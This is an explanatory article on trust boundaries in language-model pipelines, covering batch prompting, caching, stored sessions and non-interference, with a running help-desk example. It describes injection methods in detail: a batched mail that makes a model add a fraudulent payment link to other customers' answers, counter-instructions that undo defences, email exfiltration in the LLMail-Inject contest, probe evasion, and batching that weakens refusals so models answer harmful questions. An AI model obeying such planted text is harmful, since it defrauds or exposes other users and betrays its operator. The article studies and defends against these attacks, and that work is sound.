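# Trust boundaries between messages in language model pipelines: batching, caching and session state

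## What a trust context is and how pipelines merge them

A large language model takes a piece of text and produces a likely continuation. Companies build services on such models to answer customer mail, summarise documents or act on a user's behalf, and a single service may handle text from thousands of people who should not be able to read or influence one another's work. Ordinary web services keep these people apart with logins, separate database records and permission checks. A service built on a language model needs all of these, but text from different people can also mix in the prompt, which is the text given to the model. Long prompts take time and money to process. To reduce both, operators put several messages into one prompt, reuse earlier computation or answers, and keep conversations on a server so that nobody has to send them again. Each of these methods can combine text that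 should have stayed separate.

### One call, one sequence of tokens

A chat product shows a conversation as a series of messages, but the model receives a single sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words in numerical form. Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, part of the documentation for a software library that runs such models, explains that a developer supplies a list of messages, each with a role such as system, user or assistant. A template then converts the list into one sequence, often with control tokens that mark where each role begins. If the answer depends on a sender's identity or access rights, somebody has to write them into that sequence or enforce them elsewhere.

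A call is one request to a model, with one prompt and one output. In *Conflux*, Buckley and Schroeder de Witt (2026) write it as a function M: Σ* → Δ(A × Σ*), which takes a finite string of tokens and returns a probability distribution over pairs of a proposed action and further text. The function has no state, so it keeps nothing once the call ends. A model appears to remember an earlier turn of a chat only because someone has put that turn into the new prompt. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* instructs developers to send the full history with every call and allows them to include assistant turns that the model never wrote.

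Providers do offer memory, but they store it outside the model. Anthropic has a beta feature that keeps a conversation between requests and drops it five minutes after the last request. OpenAI saves responses for 30 days by default. It also offers conversation objects, which have a durable identifier and are exempt from the 30-day limit.

The model cannot reliably tell instructions in the sequence from material it should only process. This makes prompt injection possible, where text arrives as data and the model follows it as an instruction. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which David C wrote for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, gives the example of a recruiter's system that scores CVs. A candidate hides a line in the CV telling the system to approve it, and the model may comply. Developers can fix a similar weakness in databases with queries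 that keep commands and values apart. David C doubts that language models will ever get an equivalent fix, because a model only predicts the next token and has no separate category for commands.

Experiments support this doubt. None of the nine models in *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?* (2024) had a dedicated mechanism for separating instructions from data, and neither prompt wording nor further training produced one that was both reliable and useful. Those models are now old, but *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) still describes delimiters and role labels as good engineering practice but not a hard security boundary.

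Buckley and Schroeder de Witt give a short proof that better training cannot close the gap completely. In their proof, the model sees the same tokens and the same user request in two situations. In one, a colleague with the right to order an action wrote the document; in the other, a stranger wrote the identical words. Any deterministic rule that uses only the tokens and the request must give the same verdict both times, so it either allows the stranger's action or blocks the colleague's. The correct verdict depends on who wrote the document, which is recorded outside the model if it is recorded at all.

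Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, reach a similar conclusion from the architecture. A model first turns each token into a vector, and the same token gets the same vector whoever wrote it. If trusted and untrusted text are equally likely, the smallest achievable error rate in guessing which one a vector came from is ½(1 − TV), where TV is the total variation distance between the two distributions of vectors. TV is 0 if the distributions coincide and 1 if they do not overlap, so any overlap leaves some error. The raw vectors clearly overlap. Pant and colleagues assume that the vectors in deeper layers, where the model has mixed in context and position, also overlap, and that part of the argument depends on this assumption. Their theorem also exempts systems in which something outside the model decides on permissions.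 Neither proof shows how often injections succeed.

### The help desk and its boundaries

Suppose a company runs a help desk for several client firms, including a furniture shop and a travel agency. Anyone can write in. One model call sorts each message by firm and subject, and another drafts an answer using the firm's records. In simple cases the system immediately changes a delivery date or issues a refund.

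A principal is a person or organisation on whose behalf a system sends text or takes an action, though usage varies. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt count any user or agent that can author information. *MPAC* (2026), a proposed protocol for coordinating agents that belong to different parties, reserves the word for an entity on whose behalf an agent acts and to whom the agent is accountable. Anthropic's document on how its Claude models should behave uses the word for those whose instructions the model should give weight to, and excludes documents and tool results. At the help desk, the customer who writes in is a principal because the reply is for them, but that does not by itself entitle them to give the help desk orders.

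The furniture shop and the travel agency are also tenants, customers of a shared service whose data should stay separate from other customers' data. A trust context is a set of text, stored state and permissions that should be able to influence one another because they are under the same principal's authority and have the same level of trust. A trust boundary separates two trust contexts, and neither information nor influence should cross it without a check.

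The help desk has a boundary between firms, so the travel agency's bookings must not appear in the furniture shop's replies. Within each firm there is a boundary between customers, because two people who bought the same sofa have no claim on each other's addresses or refunds. A third boundary, between the operator's instructions and incoming mail, is asymmetric because the instructions should shape every answer, but mail from the public should not change them.

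*The Stochastic Deputy* (2026) documents how the separation between firms fails when the model chooses whose records to open, even though firms have contracts and account numbers to tell them apart. In the experiments, a tool accepted a tenant identifier from the model and checked it against what the caller had a right to see. Given a plausible pretext, the model requested records outside its proper scope in 26 of 41 trials, and the check allowed all 26 requests. The help desk has the same problem because it has a right to every client's records, so checking that right cannot catch a request for the wrong client's records.

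A trust context is different from a user account or a conversation. An account establishes who logged in. *The Illusion of Local Privacy* (2026) notes that, for saved conversation state, a valid credential gives access to the service without establishing that the client owns the state it asks for. When a clerk at the furniture shop pastes a customer's letter into a chat with the assistant, that one conversation holds text from two principals, and the customer's own affairs may run over several conversations in a month.

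Message roles are the least reliable guide to trust context. Mail from every customer of every firm can reach the model under the same "user" role, which marks a position in the format and doesn't identify the writer. Models also rely on the role tag less than on style. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) found that the style of a text affects who the model treats as the speaker more than the tag does.

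### Non-interference

Computer scientists had a precise way of stating such boundaries long before language models. Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*, called one group of users non-interfering with another if what the first group does has no effect on what the second group can see. Rushby (1992), in *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies*, restated this as a test by deletion. Let a machine start in state s₀ and process a sequence of actions α. Now "purge" the sequence: strike out every action by a party that must not interfere with party v. The machine is secure if, for any action a that v then performs,

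output(run(s₀, α), a) = output(run(s₀, purge(α, v)), a),

where run gives the state the machine ends up in. Party v gets the same result whether or not the others were ever there.

The translation to a language model service is direct. Let P be the shared instructions, q₁ to qₙ messages from n different principals, and rᵢ the answer to qᵢ. Yue and Yao (2025), in *Efficient but Vulnerable*, state the ideal for messages that travel in one prompt: only qᵢ should influence rᵢ. Rushby's machine is deterministic and a model's answers usually involve chance, so the comparison has to be between probability distributions:

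Dist(rᵢ | P, q₁, …, qₙ) = Dist(rᵢ | P, qᵢ)

for every i and every possible content of the other messages. In words, the answer to one message may depend on the shared instructions and on that message, and on nothing that another principal wrote. Malice plays no part in the condition. An innocent letter that shifts its neighbour's answer violates it too.

The equation protects people only if P and rᵢ have the right contents. P must contain only text that all n principals are allowed to share. If the help desk puts the private instructions of both the furniture shop and the travel agency into one P, a traveller can receive the furniture shop's discount rules even though the equation holds. Goguen and Meseguer count everything the system gives a user as output. For the full guarantee, a service must likewise include in rᵢ the answer's wording, any action taken and how long the answer took.

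A violation can damage confidentiality or integrity. Confidentiality is lost when someone learns another principal's text, as when a reply about a sofa contains a different buyer's address. Integrity is lost when someone changes another principal's answer or an action taken for them. For example, one letter could put a false payment link into everybody's replies or trigger a refund on a stranger's order. The distinction comes from older security models. *SPA* (2026), which applies them to language model agents, credits Bell and LaPadula with the confidentiality rule that sensitive data should not flow to a destination that lacks authority to receive it. Biba's integrity rule is that data of low trustworthiness should not influence actions that require more trustworthy data. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) reduces the two rules to asking, for any piece of data, who may observe it and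 which sources influenced it.

Both losses appear in the equation as a dependence of rᵢ on some qⱼ, but the attacker can be either a reader i who learns something about qⱼ or a writer j who steers rᵢ. One loss often occurs without the other. The sender of the false payment link may never see the replies it alters, and so learns nothing. An unusually quick response can reveal what somebody else sent earlier without changing any answer.

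Strict non-interference would also forbid things that a help desk needs. If a customer reports that an assembly manual is wrong, the furniture shop will want to tell other buyers. Rushby handled such cases by allowing influence only along certain channels. In his main example, an encryption controller, messages may pass from the plaintext side to the network side only through the encryption device, except for their headers, which may use a dedicated bypass. At the help desk, an employee who reads the report and rewrites the standard answer is such a channel, and the employee's review is the check that the definition of a trust boundary refers to.

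### Where pipelines join contexts

Use of the same model by many tenants does not by itself merge anything. *Securing the Agent* (2026) argues that tenants can safely share a model so long as only documents they may see enter each prompt, with one reservation: that arrangement protects what goes into the prompt and does nothing about what the model may have memorised in training. A pipeline that gave every principal's text its own call, and reused nothing afterwards, would meet the non-interference condition almost automatically. The usual economies depart from that arrangement in different ways:

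- Batch prompting puts several messages into one prompt and asks for all the answers in one output, so the messages share a token sequence, and Yue and Yao have measured how readily one of them redirects the rest.
- Prefix caching keeps the intermediate computation for the opening part of a prompt and reuses it when a later prompt opens identically, a common practice according to *Systematization of Knowledge* (2025), so requests share computation and one user may notice the time that another's request has saved.
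- Response caching keeps finished answers and returns one without running the model when a later request matches, so two people share an answer that the model wrote for one of them.
- Stored sessions keep history, summaries, tool results and permissions on a server under an identifier, so anyone who presents the identifier shares that state unless the service checks whose it is.

Batch prompting is the most direct way to merge trust contexts. In information-flow control, every piece of data carries a label for its origin, and the label travels with the data. Nobody yet knows how to trace these labels through a language model. For now, according to *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), the only safe assumption is that an output carries the labels of all the inputs. Under that assumption, each answer from a batched prompt would carry the labels of every message in the batch.

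Under that rule, if one call contains a sofa buyer's complaint and a traveller's question, every sentence of the output carries both labels. Only someone entitled to read both letters may read the output, so neither the buyer nor the traveller may. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt's rule allows an action only if every principal who influenced it has authority for it, so it blocks the sofa refund, over which the traveller has no authority. Applied strictly, these rules leave the help desk with nothing it can deliver. An operator who splits the output by answer number and sends each customer their part is relying on the model to have kept the letters separate. Often it will have done so, but the operator cannot confirm this from the labels.

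### Two hard cases

One person's inbox is not a single trust context, even though its owner may read everything in it, because the mail comes from many senders. *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) tested what happens when it is treated as one. The team built a simulated email assistant, and 839 participants attacked it by sending it mail. In one setting, the owner asked about a quarterly budget and the assistant fetched the ten most relevant emails. The attacker's email had to make the assistant send out a profit forecast from another of the ten. When the team replayed collected attacks on later models, the attacks succeeded 58% of the time against GPT-4o and 47% against GPT-5 mini. Of 500 new attacks the team generated, 90 worked on GPT-5.4-mini and 10 on GPT-5.2. The newer models probably resist better, although the two sets of attacks are not the same.

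By the definition above, the inbox contains one trust context per sender, plus the owner's. The owner's right to read everything removes the confidentiality boundary for the owner only. A summary for the owner should depend on all ten emails, and the equation for n separate answers does not apply to it because one person asked for one answer. A boundary still applies to actions and to anything that leaves the inbox. For this boundary, David C passes on the simple rule that a model's privileges drop to those of the party whose text it processes. Under this rule, an assistant that has just read a stranger's email could not send the forecast anywhere. It also could not accept the meeting the stranger proposed, even if the owner had asked it to.

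The same tension appears between two employees of one firm with different access rights. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt describe Ava, who asks an agent to update a customer's record with the status given in a report by Ben. Ava influenced the update by requesting it and Ben by supplying the value, so their rule allows it only if both may change customer records. If Ben may not, the system refuses, although Ava could have read the report and typed the value in herself. This is a real drawback, but it protects against Ben writing a false status to get it into a record he cannot change himself. Under their rule, Ben's rights do not restrict actions the agent takes before reading his text, because he has not influenced them. Ava could also grant Ben a specific, recorded right, although *Conflux* only specifies such grants and does not yet enable them in a running system.

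Confidentiality needs the same treatment. *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (2026) models each user of a shared assistant as a separate principal with a private context and a level of authority, and the assistant sees only what an access-control policy releases from each context. Ava and Ben therefore have different trust contexts even though they share an employer, a tenant identifier and possibly a conversation. At the help desk, a cache or session store that separates the furniture shop's data from the travel agency's can still expose a manager's file to a clerk in the same company.

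## Several messages in one prompt: how one can change the answers to the others

An operator with N messages would normally make N calls and repeat the same instructions and worked examples in each. *Batch Prompting* (2023), by Cheng, Kasai and Yu, introduced the method of putting b messages in each prompt, which reduces the number of calls to N/b. They intended it for people who test a model on a large dataset or handle many customer requests.

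Engineers also use "batching" to mean running separate prompts together on the same processors. This hardware batching does not join the text of the prompts, so it creates none of the problems described in this section.

### From five mails to one prompt

With batch prompting, a program at the help desk could collect five mails and put them in one prompt, labelled Q1 to Q5, below the shared instructions P. The model would return one output with answers labelled A1 to A5. A second program would split the output at the labels and send each answer to the customer whose mail has the same number. If ‖ stands for joining two strings, the prompt is P‖q₁‖…‖q₅ and the output is r₁‖…‖r₅.

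Inside the model, information moves between tokens through components called attention heads. For each token, a head assigns a weight to that token and to every token before it, then takes a weighted average of the information at those positions. In the standard design, the weight that position t gives to position s is

a(t, s) = exp(xₜ·yₛ/√d) / Σᵤ≤ₜ exp(xₜ·yᵤ/√d), for s ≤ t.

The head derives the vector xₜ from the token at t and the vector yₛ from the token at s, and each vector has d entries. The only restriction is that s cannot come after t. No term in the formula depends on who wrote a token or which mail it belongs to, and every earlier token gets a positive weight because exponentials are positive. All five mails come before the first word of A1, so every answer can draw on every mail, including mails listed after the one it answers.

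Suppose Q1 asks when a sofa will arrive, Q2 asks about a baggage allowance, Q4 requests a refund for a broken lamp and Q5 asks to move a flight. In Q3, a fraudster asks an ordinary question about a table and then demands that every answer in the list end with a link to a certain payment page. When the model reaches the end of A1, it can attend to that demand, which resembles the formatting rules in P. If the model complies, it adds the link to A1 and to every later answer.

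The output still has five correctly numbered answers, so the splitting program detects no error. The sofa buyer receives a correct delivery date and a fraudulent link from the shop's own address, and cannot see the mail that caused the link to be included. The fraudster did not need to know who else was in the batch.

### How often it works

Yue and Yao built a benchmark called BatchSafeBench to measure this. They took 200 questions from GSM8K, a set of math word problems, and 200 from HotpotQA, a set of reading comprehension questions. They grouped the questions in fives, making 40 batches from each source. GPT-4o drafted many attack instructions, and the researchers kept 150 that were different enough from one another.

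Fifty of these are content attacks, which add something to each answer, such as an advertisement or a link, without changing the reasoning. The other hundred are reasoning attacks, which interfere with how the model reaches or states its answers. Fifty of those are suited to mathematics (for instance, subtract one from every result) and fifty to reading comprehension. Each batch was tested with 50 content attacks and 50 reasoning attacks, one at a time, with the instruction appended to a randomly chosen question. This gives 80 × 100 = 8,000 test batches.

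The attack success rate, the share of answers that show the intended effect, averaged 92.5% for GPT-4o, 69.8% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 62.8% for Qwen2.5-7B. It reached 96.8% for DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length before answering, but Yue and Yao ran that model on only 100 batches. No model flagged a batch as unsafe. When an attack failed, the model had ignored the instruction.

GPT-4o judged whether each attack had worked, and it agreed with a human reviewer on 98.5% of a sample. But the success rate covers all five answers, including the answer to the question that carried the attack, and a sender who changes only their own answer harms nobody else. Since that answer is a fifth of the total, a success rate of s over all five implies a rate of at least (5s − 1)/4 over the other four. This lower bound is about 91% for GPT-4o, 62% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and just over half for Qwen2.5-7B,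 so the attacks still succeeded on most of the other answers for all three models.

Many of the attacks would do little damage in practice. Some ask only for an encouraging phrase before each answer, or for at least three bullet points. They still show that one sender can control the text another receives, which violates non-interference. The reasoning attacks could harm a customer more. They lowered GPT-4o's accuracy on GSM8K from 92.0% to 24.6%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's from 96.2% to 38.4%. Content attacks were not meant to cause wrong answers, but they lowered GPT-4o's accuracy on HotpotQA from 88.7% to 79.9%. Yue and Yao traced such errors to attacks that made the model write an unrelated phrase before it answered.

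Yue and Yao found that every model they compared was most vulnerable when the attack was in the first question. Attacks in the last question also worked better than attacks in the middle. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the gap between the beginning and the middle was as large as 27 percentage points. Yue and Yao suggest that models learn in training to expect important instructions at the beginning or end of an input.

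Larger batches offered little protection. Doubling the batch from five questions to ten lowered the attack's success rate from 92.5% to 91.9% against GPT-4o and from 62.8% to 58.7% against Qwen2.5-7B, so the same instruction reached about twice as many people.

The wording of the added text had a much larger effect. When the researchers replaced the harmless phrases in the content attacks with hate speech, the success rate fell to 30.9% for GPT-4o and 10.1% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, though it stayed at 95.1% for DeepSeek-R1. The models were reacting to offensive language, which a polite sentence with a link to a fake payment page does not contain.

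### Newer measurements

All these models date from 2024 or early 2025, and no one seems to have published a rerun of BatchSafeBench on current ones. Yue and Yao found that more accurate models tended to be more vulnerable, perhaps because they follow instructions better. However, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was an exception, and a trend across seven models is weak evidence about the models of late 2026.

Nagaraja, Bagari and Bahsi (2026), in *When Prompts Control Robots*, directly compared one shared call with separate calls in a system that plans for several simulated robots in a kitchen. Normally, one call receives the observations of all the robots and returns an action for each. The researchers added a notice to the observations of one robot, Alice, saying that a mug and an egg were contaminated and had to be broken. They did not change the observations of a second robot, Bob. With the shared call,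 Bob still helped break the items in all five runs of one experiment and in three of five runs when they repeated it. When each robot had its own call, Bob did so in none of five runs.

Five runs are very few. If the true rate with separate calls were 45%, five clean runs would still occur about one time in twenty. The result is more convincing than the numbers alone because it has a clear mechanism, which is that separate calls removed the notice from Bob's prompt. They did not isolate Bob completely, since the robots still shared a list of subtasks and a memory. In a further test, a notice written to exploit this reached Bob through the memory and worked in one run of five. Although the study is recent, its model, GPT-4o mini, is one of those in BatchSafeBench.

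Nagaraja and colleagues also found that a notice in Bob's observations, which came second in the prompt, never affected Alice. They say the model has already chosen Alice's action when it reaches the notice. This cannot be right for an ordinary call, because the model processes the whole prompt before it writes any output. GPT-4o's average in BatchSafeBench is also too high to come from attacks that affect only later answers. The one-way pattern may come from how the model divided work between the robots, or from chance. Nagaraja and colleagues' advice to put untrusted input last in a shared prompt is therefore a poor basis for a design, and a help desk could not follow it because all its mail is untrusted.

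Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *Position, Role or Label?*, studied a milder conflict on 14 open-weight models, including the Qwen 3.5 family from 2026. Two lines made incompatible requests, such as different capitalisation for the same field name. When both were in one message, the first line won in 72% to 95% of the replies that followed either. When each line had its own message, the first line's share fell by 20 to 61 percentage points, so results from one arrangement of a prompt may not carry over to another. The first line's advantage fits that of the first question in BatchSafeBench, although here neither line was hostile and a single reply could not follow both.

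A similar problem affects models that rank documents. *The Vulnerability of LLM Rankers to Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026) revisits work in which a model compares several passages in one prompt and text inside one of them makes the model favour that passage. Those passages compete for a single answer, whereas the messages in a batch are unrelated and each gets its own answer. For the newest commercial models, the closest evidence is *Safety in Batches?* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026), which found that batching weakens refusals in GPT-5.3, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Gemini 3 Flash even without an injected instruction.

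### Instructing the model to keep messages apart

The easiest defence to add is another instruction. Yue and Yao put one before the questions, asking the model to treat each as an independent request from a different user and to ignore demands that apply to the whole batch. They then let the attacker add a counter-instruction, claiming that all the questions came from the same person and so the rule did not apply. The table gives the average attack success rate in each case.

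| Model | No defence | Defence instruction | Defence instruction and counter-instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 92.5% | 46.2% | 80.9% |
| GPT-4o mini | 93.2% | 52.8% | 84.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 69.8% | 0.7% | 1.7% |
| Llama 3 70B | 75.8% | 55.4% | 67.0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 64.0% | 49.1% | 58.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 62.8% | 57.6% | 61.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (100 batches) | 96.8% | 85.7% | 91.5% |

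The defence is weak for most models, and the counter-instruction undoes much of its effect. The attacker's claim is false, but the model cannot check it from the prompt.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet is an exception. It kept to the operator's instruction and in several cases explicitly refused the manipulative one. This shows that a model can keep messages apart well when the operator asks it to, and there is no reason to think the ability has since disappeared. But it is not guaranteed. The 8,000 batches contain 40,000 answers, so 1.7% is still about 680 answers. The researchers also tried only one handwritten counter-instruction, while a determined attacker would try many and keep the most effective one.

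The position of the defence instruction may matter too. Developers usually put such rules in the system message, the part of the prompt set aside for the operator. In tests by Laddha and colleagues, Qwen 3 models followed a line in an opening system message over a later line in only 6% to 17% of decided conflicts, and Qwen 3.5 models did so in 12% to 42%. The two gpt-oss models, which OpenAI trained to rank the operator's messages above the user's, did so in 63% and 76%. These were ordinary conflicts over matters such as file names and formats, so the figures are not attack success rates, but they are a reason to test the instruction in the position where it will be used.

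### Looking inside the model

Yue and Yao also tried to find out which parts of a model carry an instruction from one message into the answer to another. They used activation patching on Llama 3.2 3B, replacing one internal value at a time and recording how the output changed.

They wrote pairs of prompts that differed in a single word. In the attack version, the added text had to follow "every answer"; in the harmless version, only "this answer". Both prompts ended with a completed A1. After the attack version, the model should continue with the attacker's text, and after the harmless version it should start A2. The researchers ran the harmless version and saved the output of every attention head. They then ran the attack version repeatedly, each time substituting the saved output of one head, and calculated

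IE = ½ [ (P*(b) − P(b)) / P(b) + (P(m) − P*(m)) / P*(m) ].

Here b is the first token of the next answer, m is the first token of the attacker's text, and P and P* are the model's probabilities before and after the substitution. A high score means the head contributes a lot to the attack.

A few heads stood out, including the third head in layer 12, which attended almost entirely to the attack instruction. Yue and Yao call them interference heads. The evidence is limited to five instructions and 100 batches on one small model. An operator can't simply switch these heads off, because they may well also carry legitimate instructions, such as a help desk's requirement that every answer end with a case number. Yue and Yao say the main difficulty for a defence is separating what serves only the interference from what the task also needs.

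A more practical use of internal values is detecting attacks. Yue and Yao trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that computes a weighted sum of a model's internal values, on the last layer at the last token of the prompt. It classifies each batch as attacked or clean before the model writes anything, so the service can process the mails from a suspicious batch one by one. When the training data contained the same attack instructions as the test, accuracy was 98.1% on Llama 3.2 3B and 94.3% on Qwen2.5-7B. With 20 different instructions in training, it was still 92.1% on Qwen2.5-7B. The corresponding Llama figures repeat an earlier row of the table, probably through a copying error, so they can't be used to judge how well that probe transfers.

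False alarms are not a serious problem, because they only lead to a few extra calls. Missed attacks matter more, but the test for them was easy. All the attacks were short, insistent commands about every answer in a batch, and the clean examples were the same batches without them, so a probe could do well by recognising such commands. The test included no innocent mail in which a customer writes "please answer all my questions", and no attack written to escape detection.

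Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, found this kind of shortcut in probes for harmful requests. The probes had learned instruction patterns and trigger words. They did poorly on unfamiliar kinds of data, and simple methods that count short word sequences performed about as well as the probes. The paper did not cover interference between messages, but the same weakness is likely wherever the positive examples share a style.

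An attacker who knows about a probe can also try to evade it. *Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?* (2026) reports a test on Qwen3-4B of a probe set to flag 5% of clean inputs. The probe caught every plain injection. The researchers then used full access to the model to search for extra text that lowered the probe's score while the model still followed the injection, and detection fell to 47.5%. The same text hardly affected a separate classifier that reads only the words, whose detection rate went from 62.5% to 60%. A help desk's customers do not normally have such access, though anyone can download an open-weight model and practise on it. Running two different detectors would make evasion harder, but an attacker who knew of both could try to evade both.

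### One owner, many senders

The email assistant in LLMail-Inject serves one owner, so its answers may legitimately use mail from every sender. Abdelnabi and colleagues ran the attacks on it as a public contest, published the results in June 2025 and revised them in October 2026.

An attack fully succeeded only if the assistant retrieved the attacker's email, the defence missed it, and the assistant sent a message with the right content to the right address. Participants could see how far an attempt had got and submit an improved one. The contest collected about 208,000 distinct attacks this way, whereas BatchSafeBench has 150 instructions that don't change in response to a defence.

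The organisers used four defences, alone and in combination. Spotlighting marks the emails so that the model can tell them from the owner's request. Prompt Shield is a classifier trained to detect injections. The third defence uses another language model to judge whether the text contains an attack. TaskTracker compares the model's internal state before and after it reads the emails to detect whether it has drifted from the owner's task, an approach similar to Yue and Yao's probe. Only spotlighting is meant to change how the model treats the text, while the other three are meant to detect an attack and stop it.

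Both types of attack in BatchSafeBench change other people's answers, which is a loss of integrity. The contest's profit-forecast scenario adds a loss of confidentiality, because one sender's email makes the assistant send out the contents of somebody else's. Separating the emails by sender would not be enough to prevent this, since the assistant needs them together to answer the owner's question. The attack depends equally on the assistant's ability to send mail to an address that the owner did not choose.

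The contest's attacks often worked again when the team replayed them on later models, so an attack written for one model can work on another. The low success rate of new attacks on GPT-5.2 is not reassuring, because an attacker who finds one email that works can send it to every inbox that the same assistant handles.

### Why delimiters and numbering do not enforce a boundary

Labels such as Q1 and Q2 help the model match answers to questions, and a program needs them to divide the output. Operators can also use long random strings as delimiters between messages. A sender who cannot guess the string cannot fake the end of their own message and the start of a new one.

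But the attack instructions in BatchSafeBench referred openly to every answer in the batch and faked nothing. The questions were always numbered as part of the format. To follow such an instruction, the model must recognise where each answer begins and ends, so clearer numbering could help it put the fraudster's link in the right place in each of five answers.

If a customer requests another customer's file, an ordinary access check compares two identifiers and returns nothing when they differ, whatever the request says. A delimiter in a prompt is a few more tokens, which change the vectors in the attention formula and so make some outputs less likely. Even if the model recognises the boundary, the text on the other side remains available to every answer.

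Explicit rules about labels have the same limit. Laddha and colleagues gave each line a priority number and told the models to follow the line with the lower number. Newer models with extended reasoning did this well. Qwen3.5-27B obeyed the rule in 98.5% of the replies that followed one of the lines, or 87.1% if replies that followed neither line also count as failures. No model in the study reliably kept even two levels in order in 95% of usable replies, and none of the text in these tests was written to deceive.

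Labels can also fail when nobody intends harm. In *Learning from Others, Acting for You* (2026), an assistant received several users' stored preferences, each labeled with its owner's name, and an instruction not to copy other people's choices into its final actions. Some answers copied them anyway. The leaks that the researchers confirmed included one user's preference for a hot drink and another's for business-class flights. In a coding test, the model applied another user's naming convention and broke the rule of the user it was working for.

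Ye and colleagues offer a reason why marks have so little effect. They trained probes to identify a text's role from a model's internal values. The training text was identical in every role, so the probes could learn only the effect of the tags. The researchers then put an entire conversation about gardening inside user tags, including the model's own reasoning. The probe still classed the reasoning passages as model reasoning with 85% probability and as user text with 2%. Stating where text comes from can also shift the classification, and an attacker can write such a statement as easily as an operator can.

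This confusion also predicted whether attacks would work. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent send out private data, the success rate rose from 2% where the probe measured the least confusion about the source of the text to 70% where it measured the most. The same confusion can help a fraudster whose mail resembles the help desk's own formatting rules, even with a correct label above the mail.

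## Batch effects that need no injected instruction

The fraudster in the help desk's batch changed other customers' answers by writing an instruction that applied to every answer. Messages in the same prompt can also affect one another when no sender refers to another's message.

### Refusals

Kim and colleagues tested this on requests that a model should refuse. They put each of the 100 harmful questions in JailbreakBench, a standard test set, in a prompt with eleven harmless math problems from GSM8K. Three safety classifiers voted on whether the model had given a harmful answer. Six models gave harmful answers 62.2% of the time on average, compared with a reported 0.8% when they received the harmful question alone. The rate was 52% for GPT-5.3, 53% for Gemini 3 Flash and 66% for Claude 4.6 Sonnet. Kim and colleagues ran the tests in April 2026 and informed the companies that make these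 three models, so later models may do better.

The prompts also contained instructions that discouraged refusals. When the researchers gave four of the models the same instructions with only the harmful question, the rate was 1% to 3%, compared with 52% to 66% for the full batch. The instructions alone had almost no effect, but the researchers report no rate for a batch without them, so the effect could be much smaller in an ordinary help desk prompt.

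Kim and colleagues had in mind a single user who writes the whole prompt. If the questions come from different customers, the same result violates non-interference, because whether the model refuses one customer's question depends on what the others wrote. Models also sometimes refused the entire batch, including the harmless questions. At the help desk, this would leave the sofa buyer without a delivery date because of a stranger's mail. Harmful questions also affected each other. GPT-5.3 gave harmful answers in 52% of trials when the batch contained one harmful question, in 9% when it contained two, and in none when it contained three.

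The researchers propose two causes. One lies in training. Developers often train a model on pairs of answers, and a reward model turns people's preferences between such answers into a score R. If S is a safe answer to a batch and C is one that complies with every question, the signal in favour of safety is

ΔR = R(S) − R(C).

In four public reward models, the score advantage of refusing everything in a batch over complying with everything (ΔR) shrank as the batch grew. Beyond a certain size, complying with everything scored higher, perhaps because refusing everything also withholds many useful answers. This evidence is indirect, since the companies' own reward models are not public.

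The other proposed cause is a diluted refusal signal inside the model. When a model is about to refuse, its internal values tend to point in a characteristic direction, and this tendency weakened as the batch grew. Probes on Llama 3.1 8B helped to locate the dilution. The estimated probability of harm was still 0.907 at the end of the harmful question, but at the end of the whole prompt, where the model starts its answer, it was 0.846 for a batch of two and 0.171 for a batch of ten. The effect of the question's position fits this account. In batches of seven, Llama gave harmful answers in 41% of trials when the harmful question came first and in 5% when it came last. For GPT-5.3 the difference was smaller, 51% against 33%.

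Extended reasoning lowered the rate for Qwen3-8B only from 82% to 65%. In some of its reasoning, the model described the question as unsafe and discussed refusing, but it still answered.

Prompt length does not explain these results, although long prompts were already known to weaken refusals in some cases. On Llama 3.1 8B, an existing attack that surrounds the question with long text succeeded 40% of the time with an average of 6,654 tokens, while the batch succeeded 55% of the time with 906. When Kim and colleagues padded a batch of twelve from 936 tokens to 4,000 with irrelevant text, the success rate for Qwen3-8B fell from 82% to 79%.

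Training on batches nearly removed the problem in two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Phi-4. The training set had 500 batches of five questions, each with one harmful question. Supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates good answers, reduced the rate of harmful answers from 41.3% to 23.8% for Llama and from 28.3% to 10.0% for Phi-4. Direct preference optimisation, which trains the model to prefer a good answer over a bad one, reduced it to 0.5% for Llama and 0.3% for Phi-4. The test batches had twelve questions and different harmful content, so the improvement extended beyond the training examples. Accuracy on harmless batches changed by only about two percentage points.

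Kim and colleagues take the second method's success as confirmation that a weak preference signal is the cause. The result fits that explanation, but putting bad answers beside good ones might help even if the cause is something else.

An operator who cannot retrain the model can at least screen each message before joining it to others. Llama Guard 4, a classifier for harmful text, flagged 92% of the harmful questions when it checked them one at a time and 27% when it checked them in batches of nine.

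### Accuracy and mixed-up answers

Batching also changes the answers to ordinary questions. On GSM8K, putting twelve questions in a prompt lowered Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy from 83.3% to 76.4%, while GPT-5.3's rose from 96.6% to 97.2%. In the original *Batch Prompting* experiments, accuracy fell most on a set of multiple-choice arithmetic questions, from 46.1% to 42.1%. Longer inputs led to larger drops.

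Some tasks are much more sensitive to batching. *BatchGEMBA* (2025) had models score the quality of translations. With 16 translations in a prompt, GPT-4o retained only 2% of the performance it had with one, though GPT-4o mini remained stable at larger batch sizes. Several other models lost at least half their performance with two translations in a prompt.

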